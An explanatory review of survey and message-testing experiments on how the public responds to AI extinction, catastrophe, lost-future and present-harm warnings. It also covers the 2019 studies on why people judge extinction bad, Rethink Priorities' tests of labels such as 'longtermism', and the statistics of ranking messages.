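# Experiments that test extinction, catastrophe and lost-future messages about AI risk

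## What the messages say and how they are tested

Some people warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone, while others warn about lost jobs, biased software or chatbots that harm children. Campaign groups, research nonprofits and academics have run experiments on how the public responds to each kind of warning, mostly by showing people short texts and then asking them questions.

Much of this work comes out of two disputes. Critics of extinction warnings argue that the warnings draw attention away from harm already under way. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) call this claim the "distraction hypothesis" in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) want the public to press for AI regulation, and they argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that three years of extinction warnings have not got people to do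 it.

### Four framings

A framing is a choice about which danger to present to people. Four framings recur in the experiments. The sample sentences below are invented for illustration.

| Framing | The warning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | AI could kill everyone or end the human species | "AI could kill every person on Earth." |
| Catastrophe | AI could cause a very large disaster that humanity as a whole survives | "Terrorists could use AI to build a virus that kills millions." |
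| Long-term potential | What is at stake is the future humanity would otherwise have, including people not yet born | "Because of AI, our descendants may never get to live." |
| Present harm | AI is hurting identifiable people now, or will soon | "Your employer could replace you with AI this year." |

Extinction is easy to confuse with the loss of long-term potential because it would also prevent every later generation. But a speaker can warn that everyone will die without mentioning the lost future, and experiments from 2019 found that people often overlook that future when nobody raises it. Most tests of AI messages compare extinction with present harm, and few separate the deaths of people now alive from the loss of the future that would have followed.

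The term "existential risk" can also cause confusion because it covers both human extinction and a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, which could happen with billions of people still alive. Several studies use it for extinction only. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) combined the two in one question, asking the audience at a Harvard book talk about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A high answer therefore doesn't show which of the two the person had in mind.

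### The Center for AI Safety statement

The best-known extinction message is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that the nonprofit Center for AI Safety announced on 30 May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award in computer science, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

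A majority of Americans agreed with the sentence in an early survey, but a reader can object to several parts of it. In 2023, the research nonprofit Rethink Priorities asked a new sample to explain their answers, and reported the results in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. About 31% disagreed, and they could give more than one reason. Of those who disagreed, 36% said that other problems mattered more, 23% did not believe that AI would cause extinction, and 22% thought that AI was not a threat yet. Many of the 36% objected specifically to the comparison with pandemics or nuclear war. A few of the people who rejected extinction still wanted careful monitoring of AI, so disagreement with the statement is a poor guide to whether someone is worried about AI.

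Even "alongside" is ambiguous. Rethink Priorities point out that some people may take it to mean that AI is as important as nuclear war, and others only that it belongs on the same list. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", has the stronger meaning.

### Messages differ in several ways at once

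Two warnings about AI can differ in how many people die, whether the speaker mentions the future, how soon the harm arrives, how concrete the harm is and who is speaking. They usually differ in most of these ways at once.

The extinction and present-harm examples in the table differ in several ways at once. In the extinction example, everybody dies, at no stated date. The present-harm example is about "you" and jobs this year, and nobody dies in it. Most readers have also seen someone lose a job, whereas nobody has lived through an extinction. If people respond more strongly to the sentence about jobs, the cause could be its date, its familiarity, its closeness to the reader's own life, or that readers find it easier to believe. It would be true that the extinction message did worse than the jobs message, but that result wouldn't show which difference mattered.

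Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about jobs and children outranked messages about existential risk. They attribute this to the winning themes being more concrete and immediate, and they kept the messages similar in length so that wordiness would not distort the ranking. Their explanation may well be right, but losing a job differs from human extinction in many other ways that could also have affected the ranking. To test concreteness on its own, they would have needed vivid and vague descriptions of the same danger.

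Making a message more concrete can also have drawbacks. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports experiments in which people used an AI tool that turned distant policy risks into personal stories. Some participants focused on the personal predicament and lost sight of the policy, and the researchers concluded that more specific stories are not always more credible.

Ben-Michael and Branson (2026), in *AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments*, explain why randomization does not remove the problem. Random assignment makes the two groups of readers alike on average, but the texts may still differ in many ways. If a researcher compares social media posts with and without profanity to measure its effect, the posts may also differ in topic, and readers may be reacting to the topic instead.

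To isolate the effect of one feature, such as a mention of future generations, a researcher could add a single sentence about it to an extinction message and compare the two versions. The result may not hold for other wordings, since it comes from one pair of texts. Sampling many texts with and without the feature makes the result more general, but the two groups may then differ in other ways too. As a compromise, Ben-Michael and Branson propose generating a large pool of texts, then choosing which ones to show so that those with the feature and those without it are otherwise similar.

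### Four ways to run a test

In a randomized message test, researchers randomly assign participants to groups that see different messages. With enough people, the groups start out alike, so researchers can attribute later differences in their answers to the messages. A control group sees no message or an irrelevant one, which provides a baseline. Hoes and Gilardi, for example, showed one group headlines about existential risk, another headlines about immediate harms, and a third headlines about benefits, while the control group saw no headlines.

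This design lets a researcher test whether a message works better than no message and whether it works better than another message. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, insist on keeping those questions separate. If two messages both work very well, the difference between their effects will be close to zero, and someone who looks only at that difference could conclude that neither works. Without a control group, a researcher can't detect this mistake.

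A before-and-after test is cheaper. The researcher asks people the same questions before and after a message, often with no control group, and records whose answers changed and in which direction. Each person serves as their own baseline, which removes a lot of noise. But something other than the message may have changed their answers, such as having seen the questions before or being able to guess what the organizer hopes to hear. Kestin and Soares, who used this design in March 2026, name social pressure as a limitation of their survey and note that the audience had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title. About 180 people came, and the matched before-and-after answers cover 89 of them. Such a result describes how those people's answers changed during the evening and is weak evidence about anyone else.

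MaxDiff (maximum difference scaling) is a ranking method. Trippenbach and colleagues showed each respondent 15 sets of four messages, drawn from a pool of 18, and asked which message in each set was the most compelling and which was the least. Forced choices avoid a common problem with rating scales, where people give nearly everything a high score. The resulting scores are relative, so they depend on which other messages are in the pool. Because the method doesn't compare anyone's views with a baseline, the ranking can't show whether the top message changes minds or whether the bottom one does too.

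Political consultants and broadcasters have long used dial tests, in which members of a focus group turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script, giving the researcher a continuous record of their approval. Lawson, Fischer and colleagues recommend this kind of continuous measurement for finding the critical moments within a message, and few methods do that better. A campaign can learn which sentence lowered approval, but much less about whether anyone's opinion changed. Comparisons between sessions also need care. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes two rounds of dial tests. Between them, the research firm added a real AI incident to its script and began to acknowledge that the subject sounds like science fiction. Participants in the second round brought up films such as *Terminator*, and either change could have been the reason.

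### What researchers measure

A message can shift a person's answer to one question and leave the next untouched. At least seven outcomes matter for AI warnings:

- perceived likelihood, or how probable the person thinks the harm is;
- concern, or how much it worries them;
- policy support, such as backing for a law or a pause;
- credibility, meaning whether they believe the message or trust the speaker;
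- liking, which includes approval on a dial and, roughly, the choice of a "most compelling" message;
- willingness to act, for instance a stated readiness to write to a representative;
- action taken, such as a signature on a petition.

A single question can easily mix up how likely a problem is with how bad it would be. In their first study, in February 2024, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" various problems. They then realized that the answers might combine the two judgments, so they later asked about likelihood and impact separately. The distinction is especially important for extinction, because a person can think it very improbable and also think that nothing could be worse.

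The same problem arises when researchers use the Center for AI Safety statement as a survey question, as Kestin and Soares did. Respondents could agree because they believe extinction is likely, or because they believe even a small chance of it deserves attention. They are also only stating a view about priorities, without having to give anything up for it.

"Mobilization" can mean willingness to act or action itself, so the meaning of a claim that a message mobilizes people depends on which one the researchers measured. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compared results from 317 studies and found that the relative persuasiveness of two messages was very similar for attitudes, intentions and behavior. A test of willingness may therefore rank two messages correctly even if it greatly overstates how many people will act. This evidence doesn't extend to ratings of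 how much people like a message.

Researchers who measure many outcomes can also choose to report only the favorable ones. Readers can check for this if the study was preregistered, meaning that the researchers published their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data.

### Why ranking messages takes more people

Suppose 600 people read message A, another 600 read message B, and everyone rates their concern about AI from 1 to 5. The standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around the average, is 1 in each group. The average rating is 0.1 points higher in the group that read message A.

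A fresh sample of 1,200 people would give a slightly different gap. The standard error is the typical size of that variation from sample to sample. For two separate groups, you divide the squared standard deviation by the number of people in each group, add the results and take the square root:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1^2}{600} + \frac{1^2}{600}} \approx 0.058$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed difference, which here means from about −0.01 to 0.21. If researchers repeated the whole test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true difference. This interval includes zero. Message A could be better by a fifth of a point, or message B could be better by a hair, so the test cannot rank the two. (It hasn't shown that they are equal, either.)

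If the experiment also had a control group of 600, and A beat it by 0.3 points and B by 0.2, the standard error would be the same as before. The intervals would run from 0.19 to 0.41 for A and from 0.09 to 0.31 for B. Both are well above zero, so the researcher could say with some confidence that each message works, but still could not tell which is better.

The difference between two messages that both work is usually smaller than the difference between either of them and no message, and smaller differences take larger samples to detect. The standard error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many people. For an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.3, a researcher needs about 175 people per group. For a true difference of 0.1, the researcher needs about 1,570 per group, and with only 600 per group, the chance of detecting it falls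 to about 40%.

Comparing more messages produces more false differences. Eighteen messages form 153 pairs, and if all eighteen worked equally well, about eight pairs would still look different at the 95% level by chance.

Election advertising gives a sense of how large the effects of persuasive messages are. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analyzed 146 randomized experiments from 2018 and 2020, with 617 ads and more than 500,000 respondents. The average ad in the 2018 races moved vote choice by 2.3 percentage points, and the standard deviation of the ads' true effects was 1.4 points (the paper originally gave 1.5, which its errata corrected). In the 2020 presidential race, the average was 0.8 points and the standard deviation was 0.3.

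Across 1,149 studies of 30 choices in message design, such as whether to tell a story, O'Keefe and Hoeken found a typical correlation of about 0.10 between the choice and persuasion. That equals roughly 0.2 points on the scale in the example, a difference that 600 people per message would probably be enough to detect. But the range of results they expected from the next study included both positive and negative values, so the form that is more persuasive on average can be less persuasive in the next study. Hewitt and colleagues found a similar inconsistency between elections, where features associated with stronger ads in the 2018 congressional and state races were not associated with stronger ads in the equivalent 2020 races.

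## The 2019 experiments on why extinction is bad

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, came closest to separating the deaths of people now alive from the loss of the future. They studied how bad people think human extinction in general would be, and why, and did not test campaign messages. Participants read about a catastrophe with no stated cause, and the researchers mention AI only as one of several technologies that could bring one about.

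The 2019 paper gives no fieldwork dates. Schubert (2018) presented the British and American results in *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, a talk at a London conference, so those answers date from 2018 or earlier.

### Parfit's three outcomes

The experiments adapt a thought experiment from *Reasons and Persons*, a 1984 book by the philosopher Derek Parfit. According to the EA Forum entry *Derek Parfit*, he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He believed the difference between the two wars was greater, because only extinction prevents all later generations from being born.

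Schubert and his co-authors replaced "peace", which had pleasant associations, with "no catastrophe". They also lowered the share killed from 99% to 80%, so that participants would find it plausible that humanity could recover. The *first difference* is the gap between no catastrophe and 80% dead, and the *second difference* is the gap between 80% dead and 100% dead. The researchers say that someone who judges the second difference greater finds extinction "uniquely bad".

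A little arithmetic shows what that judgment requires. Suppose that *N* people are alive, and count badness in deaths. Let *F* be how bad it would be to lose humanity's future, measured in the same unit. If the survivors of the 80% catastrophe are certain to recover, then

$$\text{first difference} = 0.8N, \qquad \text{second difference} = 0.2N + F$$

For someone who counts only deaths, *F*, the badness of losing the future, is zero, and the first difference is four times as large as the second. The second is greater only if *F* is more than 0.6*N*, which is 4.8 billion deaths when 8 billion people are alive. *F* can also include the loss of human knowledge, culture or the species itself, as well as the loss of unborn people. If the catastrophe killed 99% of people, as in Parfit's version, *F* would have to exceed 0.98*N*, so the researchers' choice of 80% makes it easier to find extinction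 uniquely bad.

The reverse inference is less safe, because a person can care enormously about the future and still pick the first difference. They may doubt that the survivors would recover. If *q* is the probability that humanity never recovers from the 80% catastrophe, part of the lost future moves into the first difference:

$$\text{first difference} = 0.8N + qF, \qquad \text{second difference} = 0.2N + (1-q)F$$

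Once *q* reaches one half, the second difference can't be greater than the first, however large *F* is. A person who expects the future to be miserable will also pick the first difference, since they think losing that future would matter little.

### The five versions

The researchers first checked whether people think extinction is bad. Of 183 Americans, 78% said it is. On scales from 1 to 7, they averaged 6.0 when asked how strongly they felt that humanity needs to prevent extinction, and 5.7 when asked whether they had a moral obligation to prevent it. The better they expected the future to be, the worse they rated extinction (correlation of 0.51).

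For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 1,251 British participants through the online panel Prolific and randomly assigned each to one of five versions of the question. Everyone ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Only those who ranked "no catastrophe" best and the 100% outcome worst, as 83% did in the plain version, were then asked which difference was greater. The researchers then repeated all five versions with 855 Americans. For each country, the table gives the share of those asked who judged the second difference greater.

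| Version | What it changes | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Nothing | 23% (50 of 213) | 19% (27 of 144) |
| Zebras | The victims are zebras | 44% (98 of 221) | 35% (55 of 159) |
| Sterilization | Nobody dies, but people can't have children | 47% (97 of 208) | 29% (44 of 153) |
| Long-term prompt | Adds a request to consider long-term consequences | 50% (97 of 193) | 39% (58 of 147) |
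| Good future | If humanity survives, its future is long and wonderful | 77% (165 of 215) | 67% (105 of 157) |

Parfit was right about the plain question: fewer than one in four picked the second difference.

The zebra version was meant to make the immediate deaths matter less to participants. The researchers expected people to feel less for an individual zebra than for an individual human, and they chose zebras because losing them would barely affect humans. The share roughly doubled in both countries. But people are used to thinking about animals as endangered species, so the switch to zebras may also have made the survival of the species matter more to them.

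In the sterilization version, 80% or 100% of people become unable to have children. This version comes closest to testing the lost future on its own, because everyone lives out their life before humanity ends. The share of participants who picked the second difference was 23 points higher than in the plain version in Britain and 10 points higher in the United States, where the increase just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.059). Even the British figure looks low. With no deaths, the main thing left to weigh against the lost future is the distress of people who can't have children, yet most participants still picked the first difference.

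In the long-term prompt condition, participants read the plain outcomes and then a short paragraph asking them to remember the long-term consequences. The paragraph stated that humanity could recover from a catastrophe that leaves some people alive, but that extinction leaves no future. Schubert stressed in his talk that people could have worked this out for themselves. The British share still rose by 27 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 18 to 36 on the published counts. Part of the rise may have come from people who had doubted that the survivors could rebuild.

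The good-future version had the largest effect, but it also changed the most details of the scenario. Participants read that humanity, if it survived, would live for a very long time in a world "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime or depression. After the 80% catastrophe, humanity recovered and reached the same world. After the 100% catastrophe, all human knowledge and culture was lost forever. Schubert and colleagues attribute the larger effect, compared with the long-term prompt, to the quality of the future. That is probably part of the reason, but this version also guaranteed the recovery, which the long-term prompt only called possible, and added the loss of culture. Schubert called the wording "very strong" and doubted that milder wording would have persuaded quite as many people.

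Participants in two smaller samples saw only the plain and good-future versions. Among 196 Oxford students, 37% found extinction uniquely bad in the plain version and 77% in the good-future version. The other sample was 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The researchers recruited them through a newsletter and social media groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most cost-effective ways of doing good. In this sample, the shares were 86% and 95%.

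### How solid the results are

The overall pattern held in each of these replications, all of which the researchers ran themselves. A weakness of the procedure is that it filtered participants by how they ranked the outcomes, after they had already read their version. The share who gave the expected ranking differed between versions. In Britain it was 83% in the plain version and 78% with the long-term prompt, so the people who answered the second question were no longer a purely random split.

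The British shares can be recalculated from the published counts by treating everyone who dropped out at the ranking stage as not finding extinction uniquely bad. The shares then become 19% for the plain question, 39% for the long-term prompt and 67% for the good future. The effects are slightly smaller, but the conclusion is the same.

The Unjournal, which commissions evaluations of research, raised a different objection after what it called a quick skim. It asked whether the good-future version was "leading the witness", and whether quick hypothetical choices by Prolific users reveal much about the public. The long-term prompt is also leading, since participants asked to remember the long-term consequences can easily guess which answer the researchers have in mind. The experiment shows at least that many people don't resist the argument when they hear it, but not that they would stick with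 it the next day or in front of someone who disagreed.

In both the British and American samples, people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues suggest that careful thought may lead people to this conclusion. That is possible, but they did not randomly assign participants to think more carefully, so the correlation could have another explanation.

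### From a moral judgment to a persuasive message

The results in the table don't show that talking about the lost future would help a campaign, because no participant read a message and then said how worried they were or which policy they would back.

The answer is also purely relative. The second difference can grow because extinction seems worse or because the 80% catastrophe seems less bad. The long-term prompt could have either effect, since it includes the comforting thought that humanity might recover. A message that only made the catastrophe seem less bad would raise the percentage in the table without making anyone more afraid of extinction.

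People also seem to want to prevent extinction whether or not they find it uniquely bad. The 183 Americans in the first study felt strongly that humanity should prevent it, while only 19% of the Americans who answered the plain question found it uniquely bad. These were different samples, but the simplest reading is that most people think the death of everyone alive is reason enough to prevent extinction.

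The strongest evidence that finding extinction uniquely bad is linked to action comes from the group who had made existential risk their main cause. Schubert and colleagues suggest that this judgment may be a key motive for such people. But they could equally have adopted it after joining the movement, which philosophers like Parfit have influenced a great deal.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, studied how people weigh extinction against other problems. They surveyed 185 Americans in July 2022, 143 people in China in February 2023 and 251 more Americans in March 2024. In each survey, between 66% and 70% said that extinction within the next hundred years would be bad. That is somewhat lower than the earlier 78%, but these participants could also answer "neither good nor bad".

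The reasons participants endorsed most strongly for thinking extinction is bad included the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who die. The first two go beyond the deaths of people now alive. This fits the finding from the long-term prompt that people value the future once someone mentions it.

The priority people give to extinction risk depends heavily on the question. In July 2022, 63% of participants agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. In March 2024, participants ranked it sixth of eight issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transportation and car crashes.

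Coleman and colleagues also ran two experiments to see whether they could raise the priority people give to extinction risk. In January 2023, they asked half of 1,000 Americans to think about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. They then asked all of them how likely extinction would have to be this century to deserve top priority. The exercise lowered the median answer, which was 20% in the control group and 9.5% among those who had thought about the city. But when people weighed extinction against five other issues on a scale from −3 to +3, the two groups averaged 0.54 and 0.64, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

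A March 2023 experiment with another 568 Americans gave some of them a 10- to 15-minute course in expected value (how likely an outcome is, multiplied by how good or bad it would be). The course made almost no difference to the priority they gave to extinction (−0.68 without it, −0.69 with it). It also lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction this century from 12% to 5%, which would tend to reduce that priority. The two control groups answered a similar priority question two months apart and differed by 1.2 points, far more than the effect of either intervention.

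Coleman and colleagues conclude that these priorities may be relatively fixed. But neither experiment tested an appeal to the lost future. The city exercise compares a large death toll with a larger one, and the course is about probability.

### Appeals to future people

Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) tested that kind of appeal directly, though again not about AI, in *Longtermist Education Interventions Increase Concern for and Action to Protect Future Generations*. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Rethink Priorities tested the word as a label and found it unpopular. The researchers used a passage from the philosopher William MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* and ten minutes of one of his lectures. They ran three preregistered experiments with American participants, some time between the book's publication and January 2024.

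In the first experiment, 1,033 people read the passage, watched the lecture or filled in a personality questionnaire. The lecture raised agreement with longtermist beliefs by 0.43 standard deviations and support for laws to protect future people by 0.30. The passage raised agreement by 0.21 and had no clear effect on support for the laws. Oddly, the lecture clearly increased support for protecting people a thousand or more years from now, but not for protecting those a hundred years from now, who would include many participants' great-grandchildren.

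The second experiment, with 969 people, added a question about donating. One participant would win $10, and everyone said how much they would donate if they won to the Long-Term Future Fund, a charity that works on humanity's long-term prospects. People who had watched the lecture offered about 0.2 standard deviations more than the control group, and so did people who had read the passage and written a short reflection on it.

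The third experiment had a better control group, who watched a philosophy lecture on another topic. Among its 844 participants, MacAskill's lecture raised beliefs from 66 to 71 on a 100-point scale. The researchers then offered everyone up to 15 rounds of a tedious number-spotting task that would earn money for the same charity. Both groups volunteered for an average of about 3.4 rounds. Syropoulos and colleagues argue that the lecture increased effort indirectly, by strengthening beliefs that are associated with effort. That is hard to accept, because the group who watched it did no more work than the control group. People with stronger beliefs may already have been more willing to help.

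The arguments can therefore slightly change people's beliefs and how much they give when the donations are small and seem hypothetical. None of the three experiments included an appeal on behalf of people alive today, so they can't show whether talking about the future works better than talking about present deaths.

Experiments have found mixed results on whether climate messages about future generations increase support for policy. Climate Advocacy Lab's *Later Is Too Late* describes an experiment in 23 countries in which a message about protecting future generations increased strong support for government action by 11 percentage points, compared with 7 for a message about holding polluters accountable. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,654 American parents to read a factual climate report, an AI-generated letter from a person in the future, or an AI-generated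 letter from their own future child. Both letters increased empathy for future generations, but neither detectably changed policy support or donations.

Different comparison groups may explain much of the disagreement. In the 23-country experiment, the control group saw no message, whereas the parents' letters were compared with a factual report that could itself have raised support. Climate change is also a poor proxy for extinction, since most people expect their descendants to survive it.

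### The missing AI experiment

No published randomized experiment appears to name AI as the cause in every message and vary only whether the message says that everyone alive will die or that humanity will lose its future. No such experiment seems to exist for extinction risks in general either, at least not one that measures concern or policy support.

This experiment wouldn't be hard to run. A researcher could add one sentence about future generations to an extinction warning, as suggested earlier, and include a control group. A harder version, based on the sterilization question, would describe AI permanently taking away humanity's future while everyone now alive lives out their life. Comparing that with a warning about everyone's death would show how much of the warning's effect comes from the deaths.

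The nearest evidence about AI comes from a survey with no random assignment. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that in 2021, 69% of participants agreed that AI may be harmful to future generations, 65% to people in the United States, and 51% to them personally. Participants evidently found harm to future generations easier to believe than harm to themselves. But the questions covered harm of any kind, so someone who agreed about future generations could have been thinking of their grandchildren's jobs rather than extinction.

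## Rethink Priorities' tests of risk and longtermism labels

People who campaign on AI risk can warn that AI may kill everyone now alive, or they can start from longtermism and the generations who would never be born. Two well-known writers disagreed in 2022 about which introduction was better, and Rethink Priorities later tested some of the words involved on the public.

### The 2022 dispute

In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander argued that effective altruists should usually leave out longtermism when they talk to anyone but philosophers. He cited the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who then forecast a 10% chance of transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. On those dates, AI could kill readers under about 50 and everyone they know. Alexander thought this was a strong pitch by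 itself.

A speaker who starts from the moral worth of people in the year 30,000 must first get listeners to accept a contested philosophical claim, and may be accused of not caring about people who are suffering now. Alexander wanted listeners to argue about whether we are likely to die soon, not about whether anyone can affect the year 30,000.

Alexander also thought that longtermism rarely changes what people should do. To find a case where it would, he had to imagine a choice between lifting 1 billion people out of poverty for certain and removing a 1% chance of a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives to someone who counts only the living. A longtermist would prefer to remove the risk of war because of all the people who would otherwise never be born. But nobody can end poverty for a billion people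 with certainty, and he doubted that real choices often look like this.

William MacAskill replied in the comments as reviews of his book on longtermism were coming out. He said he promoted the view that protecting future generations should be *a* key moral priority, not "strong longtermism", which holds that it should be *the* key priority. He preferred to try both ways of introducing the subject and see which caught on. He added that small changes in wording can matter a lot, such as saying "the unborn" instead of "future generations".

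His deeper objection was that campaigners should promote their goals, not just a means to them. People who hear that they should eat less meat for their health may switch from beef to chicken, which does nothing for animals. Similarly, people who join only because they are afraid of dying may not care about preventing a future in which humanity survives but AI locks in bad values. They might decide that AI's benefits to them are worth a small risk, and want AI sooner.

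A commenter answered that someone who accepts the arguments about AI risk hardly needs longtermism as well, so starting with it only adds a hurdle. That seems right for recruiting people to work on AI safety, but it doesn't address MacAskill's worry about what those recruits will do if the danger to their own lives later seems smaller.

MacAskill also cited unpublished message tests by Rethink Priorities, in which educated members of the public reacted about equally well to longtermism and existential risk. He gave the three messages that did best:

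- the pandemic showed that we should prepare for other risks to humanity's long-term future too;
- each threat may be unlikely in a given year, but there is an uncomfortably high chance that your children or grandchildren will face one;
- we should ensure a good future for our children's children and for their children.

Another commenter pointed out that the messages about the pandemic and about your children's odds are mostly warnings about risk. Only the message about later generations is a plain appeal to the future, and it mentions no one beyond great-grandchildren. None of the messages was about AI. When the researchers asked how much governments should prepare for about ten risks, AI ranked last, though MacAskill didn't think that showed much.

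MacAskill reported that "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did a fair amount better than "existential risk" as names for the danger, but he gave no sample sizes, dates or margins, so the result is of limited use. Rethink Priorities had run the tests for effective altruist organizations, according to *Testing responses to “effective altruism”, “longtermism”, “existential risk” etc*, its later request on Manifund for donations to fund public tests. It said there that most of its earlier work was private and that the debate about labels had so far rested on speculation.

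Rethink Priorities published three pilot studies in November 2024 under the title *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism*, which gives no fieldwork dates. David Moss, who led the project, wrote on 23 August 2024 that the team had already run several initial studies. The researchers weighted the British sample by how people said they had voted in that July's general election, so that study probably took place in July or August. The two American studies probably took place by August as well.

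### AI safety with and without extinction

In one of the American studies, about 1,400 adults read short descriptions of eight causes and rated how much they would like "a movement that promotes giving resources to this area" for each, from 1 (dislike a great deal) to 7 (like a great deal). Every cause had a "moderate" and a "controversial" description. Participants saw one of the two at random, so about 700 people rated each description.

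The moderate description of AI risk was "Ensuring that advanced artificial intelligence is safe, through research and regulation." The controversial one was about preventing "possible threats from advanced artificial intelligence, which could threaten the extinction of humanity."

People generally liked the controversial descriptions less. The difference was large for farmed animals and for digital sentience (the welfare of AI systems that may be conscious), but there was none for climate change or pandemic preparedness. Rethink Priorities put AI in neither group, which suggests that the extinction wording made people like the AI cause less, but by a smaller amount than the call to end factory farming did for the farmed-animal cause.

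The controversial pandemic description included a warning that pandemics "could threaten the destruction of humanity". Americans liked that cause as much as one about strengthening health systems, so a warning about the end of humanity doesn't always put people off. Rethink Priorities suggest that after Covid-19 such a warning may no longer have sounded alarmist. If so, an extinction warning about AI could put people off because they find it hard to believe.

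The two AI descriptions differ in more than their mention of extinction. Only the moderate one makes a specific proposal, for research and regulation, and a person who wants tech companies regulated might prefer it for that reason alone. Rethink Priorities says it can't tell whether people disliked the word "extinction" or something else, such as a cause that sounded too radical or not radical enough.

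The study could also have missed a small effect. If ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is a guess, 700 people per description would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.22 points. The researchers say they could confidently identify only relatively large differences, and this applies even more to differences between groups of people.

Democrats liked every cause more than Republicans did, including AI risk, and the gap was widest for climate change. Women liked most of the causes as much as men did or slightly more, under both descriptions. The clearest age difference was that younger people liked digital sentience more. Rethink Priorities report no such pattern for AI risk, and they don't report that the extinction wording worked better for one party than the other.

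### Labels and descriptions

In the other American study, Rethink Priorities tried to separate people's reactions to a name from their reactions to the idea behind it. The researchers randomly divided about 2,100 adults into three groups. The first group (690 people) saw only names, such as "longtermism", and the researchers told them to judge the words without looking anything up. The second (696) saw only descriptions, and the third (710) saw both.

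"Existential risk reduction" and "global catastrophic risk reduction" had the same description, of a field that works on threats to civilization such as pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and dangerous technology. Any difference between their ratings in the names-only group therefore comes from the labels. In the group that saw both a name and the description, the description appeared with one of the two names, chosen at random, so only the label varied there too.

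The catastrophic label did well, finishing just behind "effective giving" and "high impact giving". The existential label beat "longtermism", but Rethink Priorities don't single it out in the same way. This fits MacAskill's account of the earlier tests, in which "global catastrophic risk" also came out ahead. "Catastrophic" may do better because it is an ordinary word for something terrible, while "existential" might make people think of philosophy. The result can't show whether people respond better to a warning about a catastrophe than to one about extinction, because both labels stood for the same list of threats.

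Most names did worse alone than with a description. People who saw only a name gave neutral answers more often, probably because they didn't know what the name meant.

Longtermism did badly in all three groups. More people picked it as their least favorite item than any other, and the fewest picked it as their favorite. Younger people liked it somewhat more than older people did, but few respondents were in the youngest and oldest age brackets, so the size of that trend is uncertain.

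The researchers' description of catastrophic risk lists four dangers, while their description of longtermism, which put the future "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away", mentions none, so indifference to the distant future may not explain the result. In the comments below the report, Moss offered several other explanations: longtermism is an "ism" and may sound like an ideology, its description is abstract, and reducing catastrophic risk also helps people alive today.

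A long-term-potential framing of AI would differ from these labels by naming a threat and saying what humanity stands to lose. That makes it closer to the prompts that changed moral judgments in the 2019 experiments. The tests MacAskill cited also suggest that such a framing could work, since a sentence about the children of our children's children was among the best messages. That sentence can appeal even to people who dislike the word "longtermism".

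### AI safety against longtermism in Britain

In the third pilot, about 1,200 British participants rated seven names with descriptions on the same scale. When a reader asked how large the differences were, Moss gave four of the average ratings and the probability that people would prefer AI safety to each of the other three.

| Item | Average rating (1 to 7) | Probability of superiority for AI safety |
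|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 | |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | 51% |
| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
| Longtermism | 4.75 | 78% |

Pandemic preparedness, AI safety and catastrophic risk reduction shared the highest ratings. Climate change action, effective altruism and effective giving were slightly lower, at about the same level as each other. Longtermism was rated well below the rest, but its average was still above the neutral point of 4, so people on the whole mildly liked it.

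Rethink Priorities estimate that if people had to choose, about 70% would prefer effective giving to longtermism. The figure is a *probability of superiority*, a measure they had defined in their 2023 survey report. To compare items *A* and *B*, they count a full point each time *A* has the higher rating and half a point each time the ratings are equal, then divide by the number of comparisons:

$$PS = P(A > B) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(A = B)$$

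A result of 50% means that neither item tends to be rated higher. Suppose 55 out of 100 people rate effective giving higher, 30 rate the two the same and 15 rate longtermism higher. The probability of superiority is then 55 plus half of 30, or 70%. It would also be 70% if 40 people rated effective giving higher and 60 rated the two the same, so the figure doesn't show how many people rated effective giving higher. Reading it as the share who would pick effective giving in a forced choice assumes that people who rate the two equally would split evenly. The figure also ignores how much higher one rating is than the other.

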